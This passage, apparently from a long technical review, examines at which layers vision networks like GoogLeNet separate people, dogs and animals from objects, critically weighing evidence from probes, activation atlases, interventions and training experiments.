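Averaging makes the regions look purer than they are. If 80% of the vectors in a cell came from people and 20% from animals, the visualisation would probably still look like a person. The atlas doesn't show how many animal vectors ended up in the people region, so we can't calculate an accuracy from it.

Rathore and colleagues found a branch of what look like human faces at 4c, using a method that doesn't depend on a flat map. This gives some independent support for a separation by 4c. Neither method measured how strong the separation is at 4b.

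Both methods also describe patches rather than whole pictures. A photograph of a woman walking a dog might contribute a vector for her face, the dog's fur or the pavement, depending on the random position. An atlas in which people and animals lie apart is therefore evidence that the layer separates patches of people from patches of animals, but it doesn't show whether the layer separates photographs with a person from photographs without one.

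### A probe for "contains a person"

A linear probe on each layer would measure how well that layer separates images with people from images without them. Yang and colleagues' annotations could provide the labels, at least for faces. The numbers of images with and without faces would need to be balanced, because a probe that always predicted "no face" would be right for 83% of ImageNet.

The probe would also have to separate people from the things that accompany them. With randomly chosen images, it could score well by detecting clothes or musical instruments. A fairer test would take images with and without people from the same classes, comparing bow ties on people with bow ties on a table, or flutes at someone's lips with flutes in a case.

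How the grid is summarised matters more for people than for dogs, because people are often small and off to one side of the image. Suppose a face unit at 4c has a value of 10 wherever there is a face and 0 everywhere else. The channel's average is 0.2 for a face that covers 4 of the 196 positions and 2.5 for one that covers 49, but its maximum is 10 in both cases. A probe on channel averages could easily miss the smaller face among the variation from other sources. People might therefore appear to separate at a later layer with a probe on averages than with a probe on maxima.

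The concept classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* are close to such a probe, and their accuracy for people rises with depth. But the paper shows these accuracies only as curves, and its discussion of them doesn't specify whether they are for GoogLeNet or Inception v3. The rise is consistent with the atlases, but it isn't enough to confirm that anything special happens at 4b.

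More recent work suggests that the measurement would take little compute but be hard to interpret. *FastCAV* (2025) introduces a more efficient way to compute concept vectors, the directions in activation space that point from random pictures towards pictures of a concept. Applied to all the layers of GoogLeNet, it led to the same conclusions as the older method, which fits a support vector machine. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that concept vectors can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with other concepts, and dependent on position in the picture. All three problems could affect a person probe. A probe trained mostly on centred portraits, for example, might partly detect collars and hair, and fail on a face in a corner.

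### How a bow tie can teach a network about people

Early in training, a unit may happen to respond slightly more to faces than to other things. Increasing the weights from this unit to the scores for bow tie, flute and basketball reduces the network's errors on those classes, and so does decreasing its weights to the scores for birds. Each error on these classes then also adjusts the unit itself to make it a better clue to them, which often makes it a more reliable face detector.

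A face feature is relevant to roughly 200,000 training images in hundreds of classes, while a feature specific to flutes is learned mainly from the 1,300 or fewer images of flutes. This could explain why a region for people appears as early as layer 4b, when many single classes don't become distinct until near the output. But this is an inference from the image counts, and nobody has tested it by removing the people from GoogLeNet's training images and redrawing the atlases.

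*Summit* (2019) presents a program that finds the channels most often among those most strongly activated by a class's images and draws the connections between them. For the tench, a yellow-brown fish, for example, the program found many channels for fingers, hands and people in GoogLeNet, starting in the first modules. Channels for fish and scales first appeared at module 4d, and they detected only the body of the fish, without eyes, face or fins. This is because most of the training images show an angler holding up the catch.

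For comparison, the researchers looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph had no channels for people, and most of its channels were for textures such as stripes and quills. The contrast fits the explanation, but it rests on two classes, and the researchers identified the channels by looking at visualisations and image patches. A channel can also be strongly active for tench pictures without contributing much to the network's classification.

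The dumbbell class provides evidence on that last point. In 2015, Google researchers noticed that DeepDream's pictures of dumbbells included an arm. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* tested whether arms mattered to the class, using 30 pictures of each concept from an image search. For each dumbbell image, the researchers calculated whether a small step in the direction of the "arms" concept would raise the network's score for dumbbell. The concept's score is the share of images for which it would. To exclude meaningless directions, they typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random pictures for comparison, and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from 0.5. Arms mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried. Using the same method, they found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to the "apron" class.

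Hiding faces hardly reduces accuracy, which is surprising if faces are such a useful clue. Yang and colleagues trained and tested networks including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models, but not GoogLeNet, on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. The share of images with the right class among the top five predictions fell by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Covering the faces with grey boxes lowered it by 0.7 points. The large losses were in classes where the face overlaps the object, such as masks (8.7 points with blurring) and harmonicas (8.9 points).

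This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it appears. The blurred pictures still show necks, arms, hands and clothes. A blurred oval above shoulders is also easy to recognise as a head, and a grey box marks where a face is more clearly than the face did. A network trained on these pictures could learn to detect the blur or the box and use it as it would have used the face.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on the original, blurred or covered images, to detect 20 categories of object, including "person", in a different set of photographs. Average precision for people was 84.4 after pretraining on the original images, 84.8 with blurred faces and 84.5 with covered ones. So networks don't need clear faces in ImageNet to learn to detect people later. But they could have learned about faces during fine-tuning, so we can't tell from this test what they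 could detect beforehand.

### Training without labels

Features of people may develop without labels. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, trained a VGG-16 on ImageNet's images without their labels. Their method starts from random weights, clusters the images by the network's activations, and trains the network to predict each image's cluster. It then clusters the images again using the improved activations and repeats the cycle hundreds of times.

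In the last convolutional layer, the team found filters whose optimised images show eyes, noses, faces, fingers, arms, hair fringes and groups of people. The training pictures had been reduced to edges and contrast, so the filters can't depend on skin colour. The network was also trained without labels such as "bow tie" or "flute", so the useful clue in those labels can't be the whole explanation. It may be enough that people are common in the pictures and look fairly alike. In a test on AlexNet, the method worked best with 10,000 clusters, or about 130 images per cluster. Clusters that small could easily include some made up of pictures of people, which would then act as person classes in the next round of training.

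Caron and colleagues selected these filters by hand, so the examples don't show how common such filters are. The filters also come from the last convolutional layer, which is too late to show at what depth people separate. In GoogLeNet, the labels may well strengthen features that would have formed anyway.

### Training without people

A more radical test is to remove people from the training images altogether. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* with five networks: VGG11, VGG13, VGG16, ResNet101 and DenseNet169. They used Caltech-256, a collection of 256 object categories. Eight research assistants removed 12 categories related to humans, along with pictures in other categories that included a person. The team trained one version of each network on the remaining images and another with 48 animal categories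 also removed.

They then froze everything except the final layer and trained that layer to distinguish faces from objects, using about 25,500 pictures. This is in effect a linear probe on the last hidden layer. The networks did well on new pictures with either kind of pretraining, and average accuracy differed by only three percentage points between the two. When the team instead retrained the final layer to recognise 1,000 individual people, the networks were right about 20% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

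Including animals in the pretraining images made a small difference in two further tests. The first used pictures of objects that happen to resemble faces. With animals, the networks classified these pictures as faces 6 to 13 percentage points more often than ordinary objects. Without animals, the difference was 2 to 11 points, and in VGG11 and VGG16 it was no longer statistically significant. The second test turned photographs of faces upside down, which makes faces harder for people to recognise. This lowered the networks' performance by an average of 1.5 points more with animals than without, but only ResNet101 showed a significant change.

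Zhao and colleagues conclude that general object features are enough for processing faces. However, the face and object images came from different collections, so the networks' high accuracy may partly reflect differences in typical framing or backgrounds. The networks trained without images of people also misclassified many ordinary pictures from a third collection, STL-10, as faces: about 29% when pretraining included animals and 33% when it didn't. STL-10 includes cats, dogs and monkeys, so some of these errors may be responses to animal faces. Even so, such high error rates suggest that the networks separated faces from everything else much less cleanly than the main test implied.

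The same five networks with standard ImageNet weights did much better, with over 97% accuracy in the main test and about 6% false alarms on STL-10. Zhao and colleagues treat these networks as never trained on human faces, because ImageNet's organisers released a version with blurred faces in 2021. They don't show that the weights came from that version. If the weights came from the original images, the networks were trained on some 200,000 pictures with faces, which could partly explain the lower rate of false alarms. ImageNet is also far larger and more varied than Caltech-256, which could explain the improvement just as well.

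An untrained network would be a useful comparison. Caron and colleagues cite a result in which a classifier on top of the convolutional layers of an untrained AlexNet reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 120 times the chance level. Faces are much easier to separate than 1,000 classes, so part of the success of the networks trained without people may not depend on their training. The same test would show how much of the separation at 4b comes from the people in ImageNet if it were run on every module of GoogLeNet with random weights, after ordinary training and after training on pictures without people.

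## Is it the category that separates, and does the network use it?

A layer that seems to separate animals from objects may be separating a feature that often goes with animals, such as a rounded shape, a brown colour or a grassy background. When researchers used images in which category and shape vary independently, the similarities within GoogLeNet followed shape through most layers and followed category most closely at the output. A probe can't show whether the network uses the information the probe picks up, because the probe isn't part of the network. To find out, researchers have to change the image or the layer and check whether the network's answer changes. Such tests have shown that GoogLeNet's answers depend on particular parts and textures, but researchers have learned much less from them about broad categories such as "animal".

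### Images that separate shape from category

*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) tested GoogLeNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet) on two small sets of images. One set has 32 images, half of animals and half of other things. Each half has equal numbers of long, thin shapes and compact ones, so a slug is paired with a wooden spoon and a guinea pig with a squash. The other set has 54 images, one for each combination of nine shapes and six categories: animals, minerals, fruit and vegetables, music, sports equipment and tools. Every image is a greyscale picture of one object centred on a plain background, so colour and scenery can't be clues either.

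The team checked that simple image properties didn't predict the category. They described each picture by its edges at eight orientations and eight scales, and trained a linear classifier on these descriptions. The classifier predicted shape correctly for 87.5% of the images in the smaller set and 69% in the larger one, but it predicted category correctly for only 37.5% and 10%, which is below chance in both sets.

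For each layer, the team then calculated the distance between the activation vectors of every two images as one minus their correlation. This gave 496 distances for the smaller set and 1,431 for the larger one. People also arranged the images by similarity, once by shape and once by meaning, and the team calculated the rank correlation between these arrangements and the layer's distances. If a layer placed animals close together and far from everything else, its distances would correlate strongly with the arrangement by meaning.

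In the smaller set, people's arrangements by shape and by category correlated at 0.48, although the design had balanced the two. A layer that followed only shape, and correlated with it at 0.5, would therefore also correlate with category at about 0.24. The team used partial correlations to remove this overlap.

In the first layer, shape was already above chance in most cases, and category was not. In all four networks, category stayed around or below chance through most of the layers and peaked at the final one. Shape rose or fluctuated, then fell towards the end. The table gives the correlations at the final layer.

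| Network | Shape, 32 images | Category, 32 images | Shape, 54 images | Category, 54 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The last GoogLeNet layer in this study computes the 1,000 class scores, and even there shape is about as strong as category. Zeman and colleagues suggest that people's judgements of shape include fairly abstract properties that late layers still represent. Category also appears to be present slightly before the output. When people viewed the 32 images in a brain scanner, activity in the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, a region that distinguishes categories, correlated with GoogLeNet's last three layers even after the team had removed the influence of shape.

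In an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks Represent Semantic Category in Object Images Independently from Low-level* (2018), the same team, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, followed GoogLeNet in finer steps that included the parallel branches of each module. They found that category moved above and below the chance level several times before peaking at the output. At layers 21, 39 and 51 in their numbering, category rose by more than 5% while shape fell. All three layers are convolutions that follow the pooling step in a module's pooling branch. If the numbering follows the order of the convolutions, they belong to modules 4a, 4d and 5a.

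The team suggests that this operation strengthens category and weakens shape, which is plausible because taking the largest value in a neighbourhood discards exact positions. But only three of GoogLeNet's nine pooling branches showed the change. The pooling branch also runs parallel to the 5×5 branch numbered just before it, so the rise is a difference between two branches at the same depth. Modules 4a and 4d had the auxiliary classifiers during training, which might have contributed, though three of the nine modules picked at random would include both about one time in twelve.

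In the 2018 study, category overtook shape at GoogLeNet's output for the 54 images but not for the 32. Part of this difference arises because the highest possible correlation depends on how many pairs of images match. The study compared each layer with a yes-or-no model in which two images either share a category (or shape) or don't. If a proportion p of the pairs match, the highest possible rank correlation is √(3p(1 − p)). Among the 54 images, 216 pairs share a category and 135 share a shape, so the highest possible values are 0.62 for category and 0.51 for shape. Among the 32 images, both are 0.87. The comparison in the larger set therefore favours category slightly, although people's judgements also put category ahead of shape in 2020.

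### Why the late peak doesn't rule out earlier separation

Correlations between whole activation vectors give no extra weight to the units that matter for a category. In the 2018 study, category rose above chance in VGG-19 only at layer 16 of 19. Categories also appeared late in nearest-neighbour comparisons, which give those units no extra weight either. But when Eberhardt and colleagues trained probes on VGG-19 using different pictures, the probes' accuracy for animals rose steadily from the early layers.

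The position of the objects also favours shape. Every object is in the centre of its image, so two objects with the same outline activate the same positions in a layer's grid. GoogLeNet averages over the grid just before the output, which may be one reason the correlation with shape falls there.

A better test of separability would train a probe on the long, thin objects and test it on the compact ones. The probe could then succeed only by using something that animals of both shapes share. Zeman and colleagues used this kind of split for their check on simple image properties, and it would work for each GoogLeNet module too. But the test would need more pictures, because the smaller set leaves only 16 for training.

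*Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks* (Verosky and Cheung, 2024) used larger image sets with similar controls to test two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on images with captions. The sets contained 12 to 16 kinds of animal and as many kinds of object, with 16 examples of each kind. All the images were greyscale, showed something round or elongated, and had equalised low-level properties. Both versions still distinguished animals from objects with 92% to 98% accuracy, so these properties can't explain the result.

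Shape again appeared before category, which emerged towards the final layers. But when Verosky and Cheung examined the two categories separately, they found that pictures of animals resembled one another from the early layers onwards, while pictures of objects did so only late. This could explain why probes succeed before the layer as a whole is organised by category. A probe can separate the two groups even if only one has something in common, by assigning everything else to the other. The conference abstract gives no layer numbers, so the finding can't be matched to a specific GoogLeNet module.

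The high accuracy depended on the pictures having both coarse and fine detail. When the researchers filtered out one or the other, accuracy "dropped substantially (53-80%)". Those figures are probably the accuracy after filtering, because a drop of 80 points would leave the network far below chance. After filtering, the similarities between images followed shape in every layer. So the networks had learned something about animals beyond shape, but it was lost under filtering that leaves many pictures recognisable to people.

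### Colour, pose and background

GoogLeNet depends heavily on colour for some groups and hardly at all for others. Alsallakh and colleagues converted ImageNet's validation images to greyscale and classified them again. Accuracy fell by 60 percentage points for fruit, 43 for vegetables and 67 for dishes, which the network often mistook for tableware, containers, fungi or fish. It fell by only 3 points for wheeled vehicles and didn't change for seats. Vehicles and seats come in many colours, so the network had to learn other features for them. (The study calls its measure precision, but mistaking fruit for tableware would lower recall for fruit, so the exact meaning of the figures is uncertain.)

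The study gives no greyscale figure for animals as a whole, though it mentions that the green snake class is hard to recognise without colour. The best evidence on animals comes from Eberhardt and colleagues, whose probes reached 95% accuracy on greyscale pictures with VGG-16.

GoogLeNet separates many animals, including horses, from other things partly by their upright pose. When Alsallakh and colleagues rotated the images by 90 degrees, the network's accuracy fell by 45 points for hoofed mammals and 39 for aquatic birds, but by only 4 for invertebrates. In the training images, hoofed mammals and aquatic birds mostly have the same pose, while invertebrates appear at all angles.

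Vehicles depend on pose even more, with a drop of 55 points. A probe trained to separate mammals from kitchen equipment could do well by giving a large positive weight to a unit that responds to poses shared by mammals and vehicles, but it would then classify lorries as mammals. If the training images included lorries, the probe would have to rely on other features, which might appear only in later layers. The depth at which mammals become separable therefore depends partly on what the researcher compares them with.

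The network can also associate backgrounds with animals. In the atlas of layer 4c in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, some cells that show only water support classes such as starfish, stingray and sea lion. "Hippopotamus" appears among them, next to "lakeside". A probe at 4c could therefore identify many pictures of sea animals from the water alone. Eberhardt and colleagues made it harder to identify animals from the background by including natural scenes among their non-animal images.

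Animals still separate from objects near the output in these tests, at least in related networks. It is much less secure that early layers separate broad groups almost as well as the output does, because that finding comes from ordinary photographs in which colour, outline and background all differ between groups. On the controlled images, GoogLeNet's first layer showed no category structure beyond chance. Neither of Zeman's sets has dogs or people as a separate category, so the depths at which those groups separate have not been tested in this way. The people region at 4b and 4c might partly reflect skin colour, which is fairly uniform in the atlas.

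### Why a probe can read what the network ignores

Lifeboats lost 84 percentage points in the greyscale test and tennis balls lost 58, although both have distinctive shapes. Information about those shapes was presumably still in GoogLeNet's layers, where a probe could have used it, but the network's own answers depended on colour.

A probe is trained with its own weights for a layer's units, which differ from the weights in the network's next layer. If the next layer gives zero weight to everything the probe uses, the probe can be perfectly accurate while the network makes no use of the category.

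It is also easy to intervene in the wrong direction. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision*, distinguish the direction that reads a concept from the direction in which the concept changes the layer. In the simplest model they discuss, the activation vector at one position is

x = αs + βd,

where α is the strength of the concept and s is the direction in which it moves the activations. The term βd represents something unrelated. A probe with weights w recovers α exactly if w · s = 1 and w · d = 0.

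In a layer with two units, the first might contain evidence for an animal plus brightness, α + β, and the second only brightness, β. The animal evidence then lies along s = (1, 0) and the brightness along d = (1, 1). A probe with the weights (1, −1) subtracts the second unit from the first and recovers the animal evidence exactly. If the rest of the network uses only the second unit, adding animal evidence, a step along s, doesn't change the answer. But a step along the probe's weights does, because it lowers the second unit. A researcher who took those weights as the "animal direction" would wrongly conclude that the network uses the category.

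The standard estimate of s is the covariance of x with α, divided by the variance of α. If α is 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the others, this equals the difference between the two groups' average activation vectors, called the difference-in-means direction. This direction was a much worse probe than logistic regression in the gorilla study by Nolting and colleagues, but it may be the better choice for an intervention.

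### Changing the picture

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes how pasting small pictures into photographs changed GoogLeNet's answers. The team compared the activations that support two similar classes, looked for a surprising difference, and chose a picture to match it. One difference between "grey whale" and "great white shark" was a feature that responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the top answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

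Another pair is "snorkel" and "scuba diver", one of the three classes that name people. They differ partly in a round, shiny, metallic feature that strongly supports "steam locomotive". The team thinks the network uses this feature to detect air tanks. The tank helps distinguish the two classes, but the presence of a person may not help much, because photographs of snorkels often include a swimmer.

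The team tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five images. The success rate rose to about half with the most effective patch size and the best of the four corners. The team also tried patches of random noise to check that the effect didn't come just from covering part of the picture. Some patches worked less well, including noodles meant to change the answer from frying pan to wok, and the team warns that many pairs of classes may not yield such patches.

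These results are good evidence that GoogLeNet uses the visual features in question, but weak evidence about the depth at which it uses them, because a patch changes the input to every layer. They also don't test whether the network uses broad categories. Whales and sharks are both animals, and the baseball could change the classification from one to the other even if no layer contained a general distinction between animals and objects.

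### Changing a layer

An intervention inside the network can be tied to a depth. TCAV, the concept-vector method that linked arms to dumbbells, comes close to such an intervention. The original version takes a concept's direction from the weights of a linear classifier, so it can have the problem in the two-unit example. The problem may be small in practice, because FastCAV computes the directions differently and led to the same conclusions.

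TCAV's score also doesn't measure how much a step along that direction would raise the class output for each image, so a concept could get a perfect score even if it made almost no difference to any of the network's answers.

Doumanoglou and colleagues used a related test that actually takes the step and recomputes the class probabilities. They applied it to the last convolutional layer of Inception v3. They searched for directions without using concept labels, then named each direction after the labelled concept it detected best. The score for a concept and a class runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an inconsistent effect. For these directions, the scores averaged 0.93 to 0.94 in absolute value.

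These scores are weaker evidence that the network uses the concepts than they seem, because directions that are hard to interpret scored just as high. Principal component analysis produced directions with an average score of 0.95, although only 26% to 28% of the patches they picked out contained the concept they were named after. For the team's own directions, that share was 75% to 89%.

The choice of layer may explain some of this. After its last convolutional layer, Inception v3 only averages each channel and takes weighted sums. The same step therefore changes a given class score by about the same amount in every image, and a consistent change scores high on the test even if it is small. This can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-18 ends the same way and scored only 0.58 to 0.74 on a dataset of scenes. An effect this close to the output also doesn't show at what depth a network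 begins to use a concept.

ResNet-18 classified one photograph as a driveway with 69% confidence. When Doumanoglou and colleagues replaced the activity for "road" in the last convolutional layer with activity for "building", the classification changed to an apartment building, with 22% confidence. When they instead replaced the activity for "building" with activity for "aeroplane", it changed to a runway, with 57% confidence. The photograph stayed the same, so the edits to that layer must have caused both changes. Similar replacements in GoogLeNet, such as a dog for a person, would help show whether the network uses the distinction at 4b, where the two seem to separate.

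For dogs, the most direct evidence is the experiment in Olah's slides that removed the right-facing head unit from 4b. It suggests that the network uses animal heads by layers 10–11. For people, the dumbbell result suggests that GoogLeNet or Inception v3 uses body parts to recognise objects, but it doesn't confirm the separation at 4b.

Removing single units is a less suitable test for a category as broad as "animal". Hundreds of units carry some evidence for it, so the others may make up for the loss of one. Researchers could remove a direction instead. If s is the animal direction at some layer, scaled to length 1, they would replace every activation vector h with

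h − (h · s)s

and let the rest of the network run as usual. Normally, fewer than 2% of the mistakes confuse natural objects with artefacts. If that share rose much more than it did after removing a random direction, the network would be using the distinction at that layer. Repeating the test from 3a to 5b would give a curve of use against depth, which could then be compared with the accuracy of a probe at each module.

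## How do training choices change the pattern?

Training an image classifier on coarser labels makes broad groups such as dogs more distinct near its output. A network trained to predict pixels can lose class information in its later layers. Broad distinctions appear within the first pass through the training data, and longer training mostly adds finer ones. Most of the experiments used AlexNet or networks newer than GoogLeNet, and many looked only at late layers. They show that the pattern depends on training, but they rarely show how many layers it would shift in GoogLeNet.

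### The first passes through the data

Alsallakh and colleagues compared the confusion matrices of a standard AlexNet after different training epochs (full passes through the training images). An untrained network spreads its errors evenly over the matrix. After one epoch, the large blocks for natural objects and artefacts were visible. In the second epoch, the blocks became more distinct and smaller groups appeared inside them. By the end of training, most of the remaining confusions were within narrow groups.

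Broad groups may come first because learning them reduces the training error more. The error on each image is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, so a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has an error of ln 1,000, or 6.91. Learning to tell one half of the classes from the other half lowers the error by ln 2, or 0.69, on every image. Learning to tell a husky from an Eskimo dog, once the network has narrowed a picture down to those two, also lowers it by 0.69, but only for two classes in 1,000, which averages 0.0014 per image. The broad distinction therefore reduces the average error 500 times as much, even though the labels don't include the broad groups.

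A confusion matrix shows when the output can make a distinction, but not which layer makes it possible, so Alsallakh and colleagues also tracked how strongly each unit responded to each class. The early layers had mostly settled by the second epoch, while deeper layers kept changing, and the late changes were increasingly confined to the last layers. The team concluded that the early features separate the broad groups. The timing is consistent with this, but the deep layers had also been training for an epoch when the blocks appeared in the confusion matrix, so they may have contributed. Probing each layer after the first epoch would show how much.

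Single units also become recognisable early in training. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, matched the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer to objects, parts and textures at many points during training. The network was trained on Places205, which contains 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Units for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or just over one pass through the data. One unit detected snowy mountains after a quarter of a pass.

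The network detects textures in earlier layers than objects, but Zhou and colleagues found no sign that units in the last convolutional layer followed the same order during training. Some units did switch between objects. For example, two responded to roads before one became a car detector and the other an aeroplane detector.

The rise in separability with depth appears early in training. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) reports that, after a few epochs, the classes were more separable in the hidden layers of most of the networks tested than in the raw data, and most separable in layers closer to the output.

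### Coarse outputs on early layers

If early layers already separate broad groups, explicitly training them to do so might help the whole network. Alsallakh and colleagues tested this by adding branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers. The branch on the first layer predicted three broad groups, and later branches predicted more and narrower ones. Training also used each branch's errors to adjust the layers below it. The team removed the branches after training, which left a network the same size as ordinary AlexNet.

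After 25 epochs, the top-5 error, the measure used in the ImageNet contest, was 13.02%, compared with 19.6% for ordinary AlexNet. The top-1 error was 34.33%, compared with 42.6%. Another 25 epochs brought no improvement. Without making the final network any bigger, the change closes about two thirds of the gap in top-5 error between AlexNet and a single GoogLeNet (10.07%).

The team attributes the whole gain to the class hierarchy, but the comparison can't show this because ordinary AlexNet had no branches. Any branch gives the early layers a more direct training signal, whatever it predicts. The retrained network learned fast, reaching a top-5 error of 24.6% after only four epochs, and the team itself suggests that the branches help against vanishing gradients, the weakening of the training signal as it passes back through the layers. A fair control would train the same branches on random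 groups of classes.

In *Hierarchy in Vision Models*, an informal literature review from 2024, Stevens makes a related objection. If most of the gain came from fixing vanishing gradients, ResNets wouldn't benefit, because their shortcuts between layers already deal with that problem. Stevens concludes that classifiers learn hierarchical structure by themselves and that hierarchical objectives never outperform ordinary ones. In one of the reviewed studies, from 2020, training with the hierarchy lowered accuracy on single classes but made mistakes less severe, such as confusing a cat with a dog rather than with an aeroplane.

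"Never" is too strong, since the review itself lists a 2022 method that uses labels from several levels of the hierarchy and reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.6% for ordinary training. That gain of 1.5 points is far smaller than the 8.3 points in the AlexNet experiment, which suggests that something besides the hierarchy produced much of the AlexNet gain.

In *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, Wang and Cottrell (2015) ran a better controlled test on AlexNet. With help from online workers, they grouped the 1,000 classes into 308 everyday categories, such as "dog". They trained the network on these categories for 400,000 steps, then on the 1,000 classes for another 400,000.

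| First round | Second round | Top-5 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard training) | 1,000 classes | 80.13% |
| 1,000 classes | 1,000 classes | 81.16% |
| 305 randomly chosen categories | 1,000 classes | 81.17% |
| 308 everyday categories | 1,000 classes | 81.48% |
| 308 everyday categories | 1,000 classes, with output weights copied from the first round | 82.14% |

Half of the two-point gain comes from longer training. Another 0.7 points come from the output weights, since each breed in the last version started with the weights for "dog". That leaves about 0.3 points for what the hidden layers learned from everyday categories, and a difference that small is hard to tell from chance without repeated runs. Both AlexNet studies evaluated the networks by their final accuracy, so they don't show whether dogs or animals became separable at an earlier layer.

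### One label for all dogs

In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) trained Inception v3 from random weights on the same 308 categories and compared it with the published version, which had learned the 1,000 classes. To see how the images were arranged in the last hidden layer, they used t-SNE, which draws a flat map with similar activation vectors close together.

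The dogs lay in several separate clusters on the map for the 1,000-class network but formed one tight cluster for the 308-category network. Joining the most similar images step by step produced a tree for each network. The 308-category network's tree had three main branches, for dogs, other natural things and artificial things, while the 1,000-class network's tree had no clear structure.

A single cluster of dogs is unsurprising when training requires the same answer for every dog. It suggests that the labels are one reason Doimo's examples from ResNet152 included clusters of similar breeds but none with all the dogs. The division between natural and artificial things is more surprising, because neither category is among the 308 labels. But the contrast with the 1,000-class network is probably overstated, because Doimo and Garcia-Gasulla's team both found broad groups in networks trained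 on 1,000 classes, and Peterson and colleagues judged their maps and trees by eye.

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks on as few as two classes. To create the labels, they ran ImageNet's images through an already trained network and found the directions in which its activation vectors varied most. Splitting the images at the median of the first direction gave two classes, splitting them again along the second gave four, and so on up to 64. They trained each new network from scratch and compared it with a 1,000-class network trained on the same images with the same settings.

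An AlexNet-style network trained on four classes separated the four groups at its first fully connected layer, the sixth of eight. The groups overlapped at the same layer of the network that had supplied the labels. Mehta and Bonner note that this difference is expected, since they had trained the new network to separate exactly these groups.

A network trained on eight classes provides a better test because its test pictures came from another collection and covered 1,854 kinds of object. Animals, food and vehicles were clearly distinct in this network but more diffuse in the 1,000-class network. For 82% of the objects, the eight-class network also matched people's judgements of similarity more closely. The improvement was largest for living things and smallest for body parts and clothing.

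The labels came from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, so they may already have contained much of the division into animals and objects. Training on eight classes that the team defined by hand also improved the agreement with people's judgements, but one of the three distinctions used to define them was natural versus artificial. Coarse labels don't always help, though. When the team split the images by their raw pixels, the resulting networks matched activity in the higher visual areas of human and monkey brains less well than an untrained network did.

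CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures, has separate classes for baby, boy, girl, man and woman. *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning* (2021) sorts the dataset's classes into groups so that training can move from broad groups to single classes. The groups seem to follow appearance rather than meaning, since one contains worms, snakes, chairs and keyboards. Another contains all five person classes and only one other class, hamster. Chimpanzees are in a group with bears. People therefore seem to stay together, and mostly apart from animals, when they have their own labels, but the grouping doesn't show at which layers they separate.

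### Fine distinctions without fine labels

Training on broad classes doesn't remove the narrow distinctions within them. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, used the WordNet tree to merge ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 and trained AlexNet on these from scratch. Of the original classes, 65 stayed unchanged, so the other 62 labels covered about 15 classes each on average.

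The team then tried to identify the original classes from each image's nearest neighbours at the output layer. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than in a network trained on all 1,000 classes. The paper also shows that some networks placed a macaque near other macaques, or a giant schnauzer near other giant schnauzers, despite being trained without those labels.

Much of the difference between breeds is therefore a by-product of learning broader classes. This is plausible because a network needs features for long and short snouts, or smooth and curly fur, to recognise every kind of dog, and those features also differ between breeds. The 120 breed labels thus only partly explain why breeds separate late in ordinary networks.

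Huh and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, comparing a 1,000-class network's accuracy for a whole group with its average accuracy for the classes in that group. Group accuracy was much higher for mammals, birds and fruit, but not for tools or home appliances. When the network misidentifies a mammal, it usually names another mammal, but it can mistake a tool for almost anything. They attribute the difference to appearance, since mammals look alike and tools don't. This agrees with the results of Alsallakh's team, who could not find a unit for devices in GoogLeNet.

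In another experiment, Huh and colleagues divided ImageNet into 522 classes of mostly inanimate things and 478 classes of mostly living things. They trained a network on each group and compared it with a network trained on all the classes, retraining only the last layer of the second network. The network trained on a single group classified that group better. So adding pictures of artefacts to the training data did not improve the features for animals, and may have made them worse.

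After much longer training of all the layers, the inanimate half did benefit from earlier training on both halves, but the living half still didn't. The team suggests this is because pictures of buildings and clothing often contain living things such as people, while the reverse is less common. Yang's team counted many faces in clothing pictures, which fits this explanation.

### Scenes instead of objects

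Zhou and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on photographs of scenes. Their method, Network Dissection, is the one that labelled GoogLeNet's whisker unit as a cat detector. It uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts and materials. For each unit, it marks the places where the unit's activity is in the top 0.5% over the whole collection, and then calculates

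score = (area marked by the unit and covered by the concept) / (area marked by the unit or covered by the concept).

A unit counts as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This is a low threshold. If a unit marked as much area as all the dogs in the collection cover, only 8% of the marked area would need to fall on dogs.

The team also asked online workers to describe each of AlexNet's units from the image patches that activated it most. The table shows the share of units in each layer that received each kind of description, probably for the version trained on scenes.

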